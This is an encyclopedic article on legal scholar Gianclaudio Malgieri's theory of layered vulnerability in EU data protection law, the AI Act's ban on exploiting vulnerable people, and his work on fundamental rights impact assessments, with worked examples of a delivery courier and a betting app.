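# Gianclaudio Malgieri on vulnerability and fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act

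## Malgieri's career and his account of vulnerability in data protection law

Gianclaudio Malgieri is a legal scholar who works on data protection, the regulation of AI and what he calls digital vulnerability. He is an associate professor of law and technology at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and sits on the board of eLaw, the university's Center for Law and Digital Technologies. Much of his work argues that EU digital law should protect people according to the power others hold over them, and that the group a person belongs to is only part of that.

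Malgieri took law degrees in Pisa, from the University of Pisa (2016) and the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies (2017), and then wrote a doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. While there he coordinated training at the Brussels Privacy Hub, one of the university's research centres, and he later taught at EDHEC Business School in Lille, according to *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, a profile by LSTS, his Brussels research group. He defended his thesis, which LSTS announced as "Data Subjects in the GDPR and the Protection of Vulnerable Individuals", on 31 August 2020, and most of the work described below developed from it. His current staff page at Leiden University, also titled *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, lists him as honorary director of the Brussels Privacy Hub and managing editor of the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*.

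Malgieri coordinates VULNERA, an international observatory on vulnerability in data protection. He launched it around the November 2022 Brussels Privacy Symposium, whose theme was vulnerable people and marginalisation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2022* (2023). He also leads RESOCIAL, a project on the vulnerability of social media users that runs from 2024 to 2026. The Dutch Research Council gave it €863,000, according to Leiden University's *NWA Project on Vulnerability and Social Media awarded to Gianclaudio Malgieri* (2024). A successor project, VaROS, has a budget of €1.4 million and was due to start in August 2026 and run for two years, combining the findings of RESOCIAL and three other consortia. In Leiden University's *Digital vulnerability exposed* (2026), he explained its premise that the effects of digitalisation on people depend on their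 "social position, age, health, resources, dependencies and opportunities". He has broadly held that view since 2020.

### The GDPR and the AI Act in brief

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. It puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and gives rights to the data subject, the person the data are about. A controller needs a legal basis to use personal data. This can be the person's consent, a contract, a legal duty, or the controller's own "legitimate interest", unless the person's interests override it. Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. The controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies and evaluates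 the risks to people's rights, and sets out measures to address them.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, on the market under strict conditions. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and the Act leaves most of the rest unregulated. It divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it in its own work. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants is a deployer, and usually also a controller under the GDPR, since it decides what to do with the applicants' data.

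### Labels, universal vulnerability and layers

The word "vulnerable" appears once in the GDPR, in recital 75. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. It lists situations that raise the risk to people's rights, including the processing of data about "vulnerable natural persons, in particular of children".

In *Vulnerable data subjects* (2020), Malgieri and Jędrzej Niklas, who was then at Cardiff University, emphasised that the GDPR refers to vulnerable people, "in particular" children. The phrase implies that other people are vulnerable too, but the GDPR does not identify them, and its specific safeguards are for children only. Article 8 requires a parent's consent for online services below the age of 16, which member states can lower to 13, and Article 12 requires especially plain language for children.

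Regulators had already started to fill the gap. In its guidelines on DPIAs, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded today's European Data Protection Board, listed employees, asylum seekers, patients, the elderly and mentally ill people as vulnerable. It also included any case of imbalance between the data subject and the controller. For Malgieri and Niklas this last addition matters most, because it makes vulnerability a relation between two parties, so that a healthy, well-educated adult can be vulnerable only to her employer.

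They then had to choose between two established ways of thinking about vulnerability, and were not satisfied with either. Research ethics, policing and social policy mostly label particular groups as vulnerable, such as ethnic minorities, asylum seekers and people with disabilities. These labels are easy to apply, but critics object that they stigmatise people and can lead to harmful rules. The American legal theorist Martha Fineman instead sees vulnerability as part of being human, and argues that the law should take a "vulnerable subject" as its normal case, in place of the self-sufficient individual of liberal theory. Her approach removes the stigma but risks making the term meaningless, since a protection that covers everyone equally does nothing extra for people in a worse position. Some of her critics also say she overlooks the violence and injustice that particular groups suffer.

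Their solution comes from the bioethicist Florencia Luna's idea that people have layers of vulnerability. Everyone is vulnerable, but some people have more layers than others. The layers depend on status, time and place, so a person can gain or lose them. Some layers trigger others, which Luna calls a cascade. Assessing a layer means looking at its source and at how likely and how severe the harm would be. The resulting duties are to avoid making the layer worse, to remove it if possible, and otherwise to reduce it.

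Malgieri and Niklas think the GDPR already more or less requires this. Article 24 requires controllers to fit their safeguards to "risks of varying likelihood and severity", and Luna assesses layers by likelihood and harmfulness. This match is only limited support for their view, because likelihood and severity are the standard parts of risk in almost any field, so the GDPR would fit nearly any theory of vulnerability that counts harms. But it does show that a controller can take layers into account under a natural reading of the text.

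Human rights law arguably gives them stronger support. The European Court of Human Rights has held that vulnerability can create positive duties for the state, give a harm more weight when judges test proportionality, and narrow the state's discretion. In *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001), it said that the vulnerable position of Gypsies as a minority required special consideration of their needs in planning decisions. Malgieri and Niklas write that the Court has never applied the notion of vulnerability to private life under Article 8 of the Convention. But *Chapman* was itself an Article 8 case, about a family's home, so the precedent is closer to data protection than they suggest.

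### The argument of the 2023 book

Malgieri turned the thesis into a book, *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law*, which Oxford University Press published in April 2023. It has no chapters on children, disabled people or other groups commonly seen as vulnerable. Darren Grayson Chng, a technology lawyer who reviewed the book in SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* (2023), attributes this to Malgieri's worry that labels fixed in advance add to existing stigma.

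Malgieri's argument starts with the ordinary data subject, whom the GDPR defines only as an identified or identifiable person. The regulation's reliance on notices and consent seems to assume someone who reads and weighs them, much like the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. Malgieri regards that person as largely a fiction. He also points out that consent is only one of several legal bases for processing data, and concludes that the GDPR has room for a second kind of data subject, one who is vulnerable in a given context. Mona Winau of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology found this step reasonable in *Book review* (2024).

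Malgieri then distinguishes vulnerability during data processing from vulnerability to its effects. During processing, a person is vulnerable if she cannot understand a notice, freely refuse, or use her rights, which Malgieri and Niklas had called decisional vulnerability. The effects include discrimination, manipulation, and physical or psychological harm. A person can be vulnerable in one way without the other. For example, a gay man in a country that criminalises homosexuality may understand a consent form perfectly but still be in grave danger if his data leak, and a simpler notice would not reduce that danger.

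Malgieri accepts that everyone is vulnerable in some sense, but reserves legal protection for cases that combine a significant power imbalance with a high risk to people's rights. In *Book review*, Faisal (2024), then a doctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki, sets out how a controller should identify these cases. The controller asks whether it targets vulnerable people, whether its techniques use what it knows about their weaknesses, and how much power it has, for example through data mining. It judges whether an imbalance is significant by considering which rights the processing interferes with and how severe the effects are.

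This is an ambitious reading of a single recital. The American law professor Scott Skinner-Thompson reviewed the book warmly for Jotwell in May 2025, but called the reading "aggressive (albeit textually strong)" and said Malgieri recognises this.

### A courier, her phone and her employer

Malgieri and Gloria González Fuster, a research professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, give an example in *The vulnerable data subject* (2022) that helps show what the account would change in practice. A woman does precarious work for a food delivery platform, and her employer asks for her consent to access health data on her phone. They give the example only one sentence, but the whole account can be applied to it.

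She has several layers of vulnerability. She depends on the platform for her income, and her contract is insecure. The second layer probably cascades, because fear of losing shifts makes it harder for her to object to anything else. If she is pregnant or ill, her employer could do her more harm with the data.

Recital 43 of the GDPR rules out consent as a valid basis where there is a "clear imbalance" between the parties, and the Working Party applied this to employers and employees. A courier who thinks she will lose shifts if she refuses has not agreed freely. Health data also fall under Article 9, which forbids their use without explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions, so without her valid consent the platform may well have no lawful way to collect them. Malgieri and Niklas accept that result and argue that processing should not start where no safeguard can correct the imbalance.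 They still recommend asking for consent from vulnerable people who can decide freely but face a higher risk of harm.

Now suppose the platform does not use the health data and instead records the courier's location, speed and breaks. It can try to rely on its legitimate interests, but must weigh them against hers, and her dependence counts in her favour. The change of data may matter less than it appears to, because health information may be easy to infer from delivery times, even though they are not health data on their face. The title of Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé's 2017 article on "quasi-health data", "Sensitive-by-Distance", fits this case well. If a courier slows down over several months and takes longer breaks, an algorithm may be able to infer that she is pregnant. A controller would miss this if it looked only at the formal category of the data, and would have a better chance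 of noticing it if it asked how use of the data could affect the worker.

Article 5 of the GDPR adds a further limit by requiring fair processing, but it does not define fairness. Lawyers long understood it mainly as a procedural duty to inform people and follow the rules. In "The Concept of Fairness in the GDPR", a paper for the 2020 FAccT conference, Malgieri argued for a substantive reading, under which fairness means considering the effects of processing and correcting imbalances of power. As part of his evidence, he noted that several language versions of the GDPR, including the French and Spanish, use a word closer to "loyalty". Under his reading, the platform could write a flawless privacy notice and still act unfairly, for example by using tracking data to work out which couriers are desperate enough to accept the worst-paid shifts.

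In *Scalable fairness*, Malgieri (2025) takes the idea further, proposing five layers of duties that grow with power. Strangers in the street owe each other little beyond doing no harm, and parties to an ordinary contract owe good faith. Professionals must not mislead or manipulate their customers. Dominant platforms, and above them the state, must actively protect fundamental rights. He presents the scheme as a reorganisation of existing law, but it seems to go beyond that. As he shows, consumer law does impose stricter duties on businesses than on private individuals, but in specific provisions that a company can look up. He himself calls the fairness principle "as vague as powerful", and its vagueness makes it hard for a company to know its duties in advance.

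In the DPIA, the platform would list the couriers' layers of vulnerability next to the risks and attach a measure to each. It might blur location data, delete them at the end of a shift, and exclude breaks from pay calculations. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires it to build in such measures from the start. Under Article 35(9), it must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", which for couriers could mean a union. The Commission's original proposal had made this consultation compulsory, but the European Parliament considered that a disproportionate burden. If the risk stays high despite the measures, Article 36 requires the platform to consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing.

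The obvious difficulty is that the stronger party assesses its own power. Malgieri and Niklas concede that these rules might look like "blank provisions" that depend on the controller's will. They hope that codes of conduct, certification and guidance from regulators will help, but none of these would give the courier a say.

### How labels fail, and how layers can fail too

The best evidence against labelling groups as vulnerable comes from children, the most clearly labelled group. Malgieri and González Fuster found that many companies responded to the GDPR's special rules for children by saying that children were not their customers. Fanta's Belgian site barred under-16s from any activity that relied on consent, even if a parent agreed. TikTok said it was not for under-13s and asked readers of its privacy notice to report any it had missed. They call this the "Frosties effect", after Kellogg's,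 which responded to British limits on sugar in children's cereals by declaring that Frosties were for adults. They judge the special protection of children to be one of the GDPR's most dramatic failures so far. A handful of privacy notices is not enough to support that judgment, but the European Commission's 2020 review echoed the concern that many organisations ignore the presence of children in their data.

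Gender, the main subject of their article, is a harder case. The Spanish data protection authority has described women as a vulnerable group, and the Polish one has linked gender to high-risk processing. Malgieri and González Fuster find it paradoxical that privacy law has tended to treat women as people who need protection from harm, while the data subject who reads notices and makes decisions is by default a man. Their textual evidence is fairly thin. The 1995 Data Protection Directive used "he" and "him" throughout, but so did most legislation of the time, as they acknowledge, and the GDPR uses both pronouns. The consumer research they cite is stronger evidence. A 2016 Commission study found that women were more often vulnerable on several measures, such as trouble comparing energy deals, but men were slightly more likely to take no action over a problem and to overpay because they couldn't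 use certain payment methods. Sex is therefore a poor proxy for vulnerability, and a controller would do better to ask what makes a deal hard to compare and for whom.

Layers also have a weakness, which Malgieri and González Fuster call "layerism". A 15-year-old asked a company for a copy of his data. The company first made him prove his identity, then suspended his account because he seemed to be under age, and refused access until he sent his birth certificate and a copy of his parents' identity card. He complained to the Austrian authority. The resulting decision acknowledged that the company had no reason to ask for these documents, but left open whether the request broke the law, because the boy was "very familiar with his rights" and had never felt bound to comply. Because he was competent, he lost the protection his age should have given him, and arguably some of the protection any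 adult would have had. Malgieri and González Fuster reject this use of context and insist that strong protection for every data subject must come first, so that layers can only add to it. This is a sensible amendment, though it partly brings back labels, because the boy would be protected as a child regardless of what he knows.

### Whether a controller can use it

Winau and Faisal both recommend the book but have trouble seeing how to apply it. Winau asks how much each factor adds to the risk, and how much a controller must reduce that risk before what remains is acceptable. Faisal finds no threshold at which an imbalance becomes intolerable and special settings have to take effect. He notes that this matters all the more because vulnerable people mostly use the same services as everyone else.

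The Working Party's guidelines, rather than Malgieri's account, provide a crude threshold. They list nine signs of high-risk processing, and a controller whose plans show two of them should normally carry out a DPIA. The list includes systematic monitoring and vulnerable data subjects, and the guidelines name employees as a vulnerable group. The courier's employer can therefore see that it should normally carry out a DPIA without considering layers, so the part of the system that works as a rule still relies on a label. Layers become useful later, when the employer has to decide what to protect against, and they can help identify people whom the list leaves out. But they are closer to a checklist of questions than to a rule, and two honest assessors could go through the courier's layers and disagree about whether the tracking may go ahead. The firmest instruction in Malgieri's account is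 not to rely on consent from someone who cannot realistically refuse, and recital 43 already supported that conclusion.

The second problem Winau raises is whether safeguards for vulnerable people should apply to everyone. Malgieri wants controllers to recognise situations in which vulnerable people are likely to be present, not to investigate individuals. An employer that asked every courier about pregnancies and debts would create the danger it meant to prevent. Giving all couriers the same strong defaults would avoid such questions, but it fails when different layers of vulnerability call for conflicting safeguards. A courier with a heart condition may want the app to notice that she has stopped moving, while a colleague who fears for his shifts wants no record of his stops. Winau found no answer to such conflicts in the book.

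Some of Faisal's other complaints are weaker. He asks whether children should form their own category, but the Frosties effect is a reason to doubt that this would help them. He also finds the book brief on the duty to consult the authority before risky processing, but Malgieri and Niklas had covered that duty at some length in 2020. His objection about the missing threshold stands. It is mainly about severity, and Malgieri later proposed a method for assessing severity in his work on fundamental rights impact assessments.

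In the book's eighth chapter, Malgieri concedes that a controller may not know that some of its data subjects are vulnerable, and that focusing too much on individuals can hide the structural causes of vulnerability. To make the law clearer, he recommends that legislators add a general definition of vulnerability, with guidelines that regulators keep up to date. Winau points out that Malgieri did not draft a definition.

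## The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

In his 2023 book, Malgieri asked legislators for a general definition of vulnerability. The AI Act, which they adopted a year later, has none, but Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit certain people's vulnerabilities. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

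### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(b) bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another. A practice must meet all of these conditions, with a plausible causal link between them, according to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

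The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are the most detailed official reading of the ban, but the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give authoritative interpretations of the Act.

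The Act does not define exploitation. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, ask whether a system must use information about a person's weakness, or whether harm to vulnerable people is enough. An advertising system that spots users in financial trouble and floods them with payday loan offers clearly uses such information. A system that recommends expensive treatments without considering what patients can afford may also push poor people into debt, but it has no information about their poverty. The Commission mostly requires that a system use the vulnerability. In its view, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But a company does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing about it.

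The Act lists only three sources of vulnerability. Age covers older people as well as children. Disability has the same meaning as in a 2019 accessibility directive, which refers to long-term impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder a person's participation in society. Recital 29 gives the Act's only two examples of a specific social or economic situation, extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added this third source, which was missing from the Commission's original proposal.

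The Commission interprets a "specific" situation to mean a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. Such a situation is normally long-term, but temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may count too. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it.

Distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour, and the company need not intend it. This part of the exploitation ban is easier to apply than its counterpart in Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the victim is. Article 5(1)(a) requires proof that the technique appreciably impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. The exploitation ban does not, because, according to the Commission, children and the other listed groups already have less capacity to make such decisions. People in these groups therefore have less to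 prove than others, so it matters a great deal who is listed.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Vulnerability therefore brings a person within the ban and can also make a smaller harm significant.

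### The wider wording in Article 7

Article 7(2) of the AI Act has a broader idea of vulnerability. It sets out what the Commission must consider before adding new uses to the list of high-risk systems. Point (h) includes any imbalance of power and whether the people affected are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer", for reasons that can include "status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age".

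In a 2024 essay for Oxford University Press's blog, *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Malgieri calls this the Act's most fruitful account of vulnerability. A "position" is something a person can enter and leave, and "in relation to" makes vulnerability depend on the other party. The words "in particular" leave the list open. All of this is close to the layered vulnerability he had already found in the GDPR. (The essay partly follows the numbering of earlier drafts. It cites the provision as Article 7(h) and once as 7(2)(f), and places the rules on codes of conduct in Article 90, when they are in Article 95 of the published Act.)

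Malgieri counts 16 references to human vulnerability in the Act, none of them among its 68 definitions. Galli and Novelli count 19 mentions, only seven of them in the binding articles. The totals may differ because the Act also uses the word for security flaws in software. All three scholars agree that its meaning shifts from one provision to the next.

Malgieri's main complaint is that Article 5(1)(b) omits employees, patients without disabilities, gamblers, people with addictions, including to social media, and victims of gender-based violence. He reads the article's phrase "social or economic situation" fairly generously, to include people on lower incomes, migrants, LGBTIA+ people, and political, linguistic and racial minorities. But he doubts that it can cover the omitted groups unless it is interpreted very broadly. The Commission later agreed that the phrase covers migrants, and its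 examples of exploitation include targeting people in low-income postcodes with predatory loans.

He also rules out treating addiction as a disability, because the 2019 directive covers only long-term impairments. But the directive includes mental impairments, and psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder as a mental disorder. Someone with a severe case that has lasted for years could arguably meet the definition, although most heavy gamblers would not.

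Malgieri thinks the two articles differ because Article 7 gives instructions to a regulator, which can work with open criteria, while Article 5 prohibits conduct, so companies must be able to foresee what it covers. But he says the term "social or economic situation" in Article 5 is "anything but" clear and foreseeable. If he is right, Article 5(1)(b) has the disadvantages of a closed list without the certainty that such a list should provide.

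*Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (Rebrean and Malgieri, 2025) tries to resolve this through interpretation. Maria-Lucia Rebrean, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, presented the paper at the FAccT conference in Athens in June 2025. It criticises the Act's references to vulnerability as fragmented and ambiguous, and uses vulnerability theory to develop a single, multi-layered interpretation of them, according to Universiteit Leiden's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025). The interpretation is meant to guide the bans, the requirements for high-risk systems, and enforcement. An authority applying it to Article 5(1)(b) would naturally read "social situation" in light of the power imbalance in Article 7(2)(h), rather than as a list of recognised groups.

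### A betting app and its heaviest users

Suppose a betting app trains a model on its customers' deposits, stakes and playing times. The model predicts which customers are most likely to deposit more money after a loss, and the app sends them a free bet late at night, minutes after a losing streak. One of these customers is a man with a steady job and no debts. He has gambled on most nights for a year and has lost most of his savings.

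Most of the elements are fairly easy to establish. The operator uses an AI system, and the system acts on signs that the gambler cannot stop. The free bet is meant to get him to make a deposit he would not otherwise have made. The loss of his savings is probably significant harm, especially as the Commission considers cumulative effects. The operator would reply that a free bet is ordinary advertising, which recital 29 does not treat as harmful in itself. If the gambler had lost €50 in total, the operator would probably win simply because the harm was too small.

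On a narrow reading of "social situation", the ban does not protect a heavy gambler, because gambling is a behaviour and, unlike poverty or minority status, does not place him in a recognised social group. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by excluding vulnerable groups outside the three listed categories from Article 5(1)(b). If loneliness is too general to count, a gambling habit probably is too.

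The answer might change if he had borrowed heavily, since over-indebtedness may count as an economic situation. The same app, sending the same offer for the same reason, could then be legal for one customer and illegal for another, depending on their debts. Even then, causation would be a problem, because under the guidelines his susceptibility must result from his membership of the group, and the gambling probably caused the debt. His lawyer could answer that he now gambles because of the debt, to win the money back. Luna describes this kind of cascade, and a layered approach handles it better than a list does.

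On a broad reading, his relationship with the operator is the social situation. The operator knows his habits in detail, decides what he sees and when, and profits if he loses. The ban would then protect him whether or not he was in debt. It would also give adults protection closer to that of children. The Commission's examples of prohibited exploitation already include a similar case involving children, in which a game uses AI to give them personalised, unpredictable rewards and so encourages compulsive play.

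### Manipulation and dark patterns

The AI Act's ban on manipulation may still protect the gambler. The Commission accepts that this ban may cover the exploitation of groups outside the list if a purposefully manipulative practice relies on their particular weaknesses. It also treats dark patterns, interface designs that mislead or pressure users, as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that the prohibited practices include AI-enabled dark patterns that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments.

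This makes the gap that Malgieri identified smaller than his list suggests, but does not close it. The gambler would have to show that the app used a manipulative technique and that the technique appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. A clearly labelled free bet is not covert, but Recital 29 also covers influence that people notice and cannot resist, which describes his position well. He would still need evidence about his own state of mind, which a child would not need.

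The gambler has a better argument under Malgieri's reading of data protection law. The 2024 essay lists addictive social media design and manipulative commercial practices among the things that make people more vulnerable online. Malgieri also reads fairness in the GDPR as a substantive requirement, under which a company with great power over someone may not use personal data to manipulate them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the European Data Protection Board already regards dark patterns as a breach of fairness. The gambler would not need to belong to a listed group or prove significant harm. EU consumer law has no significant-harm threshold either. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, also prohibits dark patterns, but only on online platforms, and an operator that only takes bets from its own customers may not be one.

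Malgieri has since worked on how these laws fit together. He wrote a chapter on the AI Act and the Digital Services Act for *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hart Publishing, 2026), a commentary he edited with González Fuster, Alessandro Mantelero and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna. In the same book, Rebrean and Silvia De Conca of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam cover the manipulation and exploitation bans in a single chapter.

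### Too narrow or already too vague

Galli and Novelli would widen the ban much further than Malgieri would. They argue that everyone who interacts with an AI system is vulnerable to some degree, depending on the system's design, which includes its purpose, where people use it, how autonomous it is, how it communicates and what it looks like. For example, an AI companion with a human voice can create a new dependence in someone who uses it alone at home. They argue that the words "specific social situation" allow this broader reading. Sociologists and social psychologists have long described a social situation as an interaction with roles, rules and goals, and a conversation with an AI system has all three.

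They also doubt that the wording Malgieri admires in Article 7(2) has much effect. A benefits claimant depends on the welfare office whether or not it uses AI, so an imbalance of power between them does not show what the AI adds. The provision also only guides the Commission in revising the high-risk list, and only within areas already on that list, so it gives nobody a right to protection. Among Malgieri's omitted groups, an employee outside Article 5(1)(b) still benefits from the rules on high-risk systems because employment is one of those areas. Gambling is not, so the Commission could not use Article 7(2)(h) to help the man with the betting app.

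Their point about design is good, and Malgieri can miss it by focusing on the power of organisations. It is weaker for the betting app, whose power over the gambler comes largely from the model, than for a lonely adult who becomes attached to a chatbot. But their reading of Article 5(1)(b) is hard to accept. If every interaction with AI is a specific social situation, the word "specific" adds nothing, and legislators had no reason to list age and disability. Claimants could also rely on the exploitation ban every time and so avoid having to show impaired decision-making, which the manipulation ban requires. Trivial cases would still fail for lack of distortion or significant harm, but legislators presumably meant the two bans to differ, since they gave them different conditions.

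Other private lawyers have the opposite worry. "Vulnerability – a vulnerable idea", a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, argues that lawyers have stretched the concept to cover nearly every kind of disadvantage, until it alludes to harm but hardly helps anyone interpret or enforce the law. Its main example is the AI Act, which mentions vulnerability 25 times with "little discernible overarching logic". The post accepts that the concept is useful for showing how much consumers differ and for drawing attention to non-economic harms, but rejects it as a standalone test of who deserves more protection.

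This criticism applies only partly to Article 5(1)(b), because vulnerability is just one of its conditions. Malgieri also agrees with much of the criticism, since he objects to the missing definition himself. But it does apply to a broad reading of "social situation". The Commission argues that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because violations of them interfere the most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. It also recommends precaution where harm to vulnerable groups is uncertain. These recommendations are compatible if authorities are strict about which groups the ban covers and cautious about what might harm them.

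Malgieri is right that the list leaves out people whom AI systems can easily exploit, and the debt example shows how arbitrary the results can be. But he also insists that a prohibition must be foreseeable, and a betting company could not easily have predicted that a regular customer's relationship with the company itself put him in a "specific social situation". It would be safer for legislators to add people with addictions to the list. This would bring back the labels Malgieri distrusts, and the list would always be somewhat out of date, but a company could at least look up its duties.

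Legislators have recently shown that they can extend Article 5 in this way. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The new ban describes the forbidden practices directly, and nobody has to prove that the victim was vulnerable.

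### Enforcement so far

No authority or court appears to have published a decision under Article 5(1)(b) by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in October, describes a first test that concerned incidents at AI labs. Member states had until August 2025 to designate the market surveillance authorities that enforce the bans, so the system is still young. The Future of Privacy Forum describes supervision as highly fragmented and decentralised. If a case has effects in several countries, the national authority must inform its counterparts and the Commission, which can decide whether the practice is prohibited.

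Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, so the gambler would not have to wait for an authority to notice the app. He might also go to court. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* argues that civil litigation could give authorities the guidance on vulnerability that the Act lacks. A national judge who had to decide whether heavy gambling is a "specific social situation" could refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose answer would be binding, unlike the Commission's guidelines.

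## The campaign for fundamental rights impact assessments and a method for carrying them out

The AI Act allows high-risk systems as long as they avoid the practices that Article 5 bans. Malgieri wanted organisations to assess how these systems would affect people's rights before using them, which the Act calls a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). He campaigned for FRIAs in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. In 2025, he and Cristiana Santos, an assistant professor of law at Utrecht University, published a method for carrying them out.

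### The appeal of September 2023

On 12 September 2023 Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin and Vincenzo Tiani of the Brussels Privacy Hub launched an open letter to the Commission, Parliament and Council. More than 150 academics had signed it by the end of the month. The version on the Italian website Agenda Digitale lists about a hundred names, including Santos and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

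The letter called for clear parameters for assessing effects on rights, meaningful public summaries of the results, participation by affected people (especially vulnerable ones), and a role for public authorities in the assessment or in audits. The duty would cover private organisations as well as public ones. Providers would assess a product across all its potential uses, and deployers would add an analysis of their own context. Each party's share of the work would depend on the risk it creates and its power to manage that risk, which is Malgieri's usual principle.

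The final text of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is narrower. Article 27 requires a FRIA from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. A city council that buys software to rank job applicants must therefore carry out a FRIA, but an ordinary company buying the same software need not, even though the Act treats the software as high-risk in both cases.

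Article 27 lists what the deployer must cover but gives no parameters for judging it. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. The Act leaves the rest to a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act.

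The Act partly keeps the proposed requirement for public summaries. Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, not to publish them. Separate rules on the EU database require public authorities to register a summary, with exceptions for fields such as policing and migration, but a bank has no such duty. The market surveillance authority receives the completed template but does not have to approve it, whereas the GDPR requires a controller to consult the data protection authority if a DPIA shows that a high risk remains.

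Parliament's participation requirements were cut the most. Its draft would have made deployers, except small and medium-sized firms, notify relevant stakeholders and give bodies such as equality agencies six weeks to respond. The enacted article does not mention participation. The law firm Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* explains that a recital encourages public-sector deployers to consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. The recital creates no duty to do so. The Spanish consumer federation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

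The letter's effect is unclear. Parliament had already voted for a FRIA in June 2023, and the letter asked negotiators to "adopt and strengthen" that text. It may have helped keep the duty in the Act, but the negotiators weakened the duty on private deployers and on participation, where the signatories had most clearly wanted more.

Malgieri returned to participation with Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado who had also signed. In "Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance", they argue that affected groups should take part as rights holders, not only as people a company may choose to consult. This matters for a FRIA because the deployer otherwise judges its own conduct, a problem that Malgieri's account of vulnerability also faces with DPIAs. Their argument doesn't settle who should speak for whom. Couriers may have a union to represent them,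 but next year's job applicants are harder to represent because they don't yet know they will apply.

### Damages, violations and interferences

Organisations seem to need help with these assessments. For a 2025 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland. It found that many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

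Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, partly blame the law's vocabulary for this. The GDPR refers to risks to rights, the AI Act to risks of harm and to impacts on rights, and the Digital Services Act to negative effects on the exercise of rights. A deployer could read any of these phrases as an instruction to list the damage people might suffer and estimate how likely and how bad it would be.

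They see the appeal of this approach, which lets a deployer take a list of recognised damages from statutes and case law and ignore trivial ones. But economic and medical losses are much easier to measure than others, so they tend to crowd out everything else. If a council films everyone at a demonstration and nobody loses money or falls ill, a count of damages may be close to zero, even if some of those people stay away from the next one. Counting damages also works poorly for rights that a community holds collectively.

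The contrast is a little too sharp, because the Court of Justice has been widening the concept of damage. In rulings that Malgieri and Santos themselves cite, it has held that non-material damage under the GDPR needs no minimum degree of seriousness, and that even fear that one's data may be misused can qualify. But these rulings concern compensation for an individual after a breach, and they would not help much with the demonstration, where the loss is mostly to public debate.

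The main alternative is to ask only whether a practice violates a right. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, another signatory of the letter, defends a version of this approach because a court can find a violation without proof of harm. Malgieri and Santos share her starting point but object that a deployer cannot use a yes-or-no answer to decide which of several problems to fix first. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave try to solve this by treating risk as uncertainty about whether a practice would turn out to be a violation. Malgieri and Santos argue that the deployer could then judge a practice by little except its resemblance to clear violations, and people disagree about which violations are clear.

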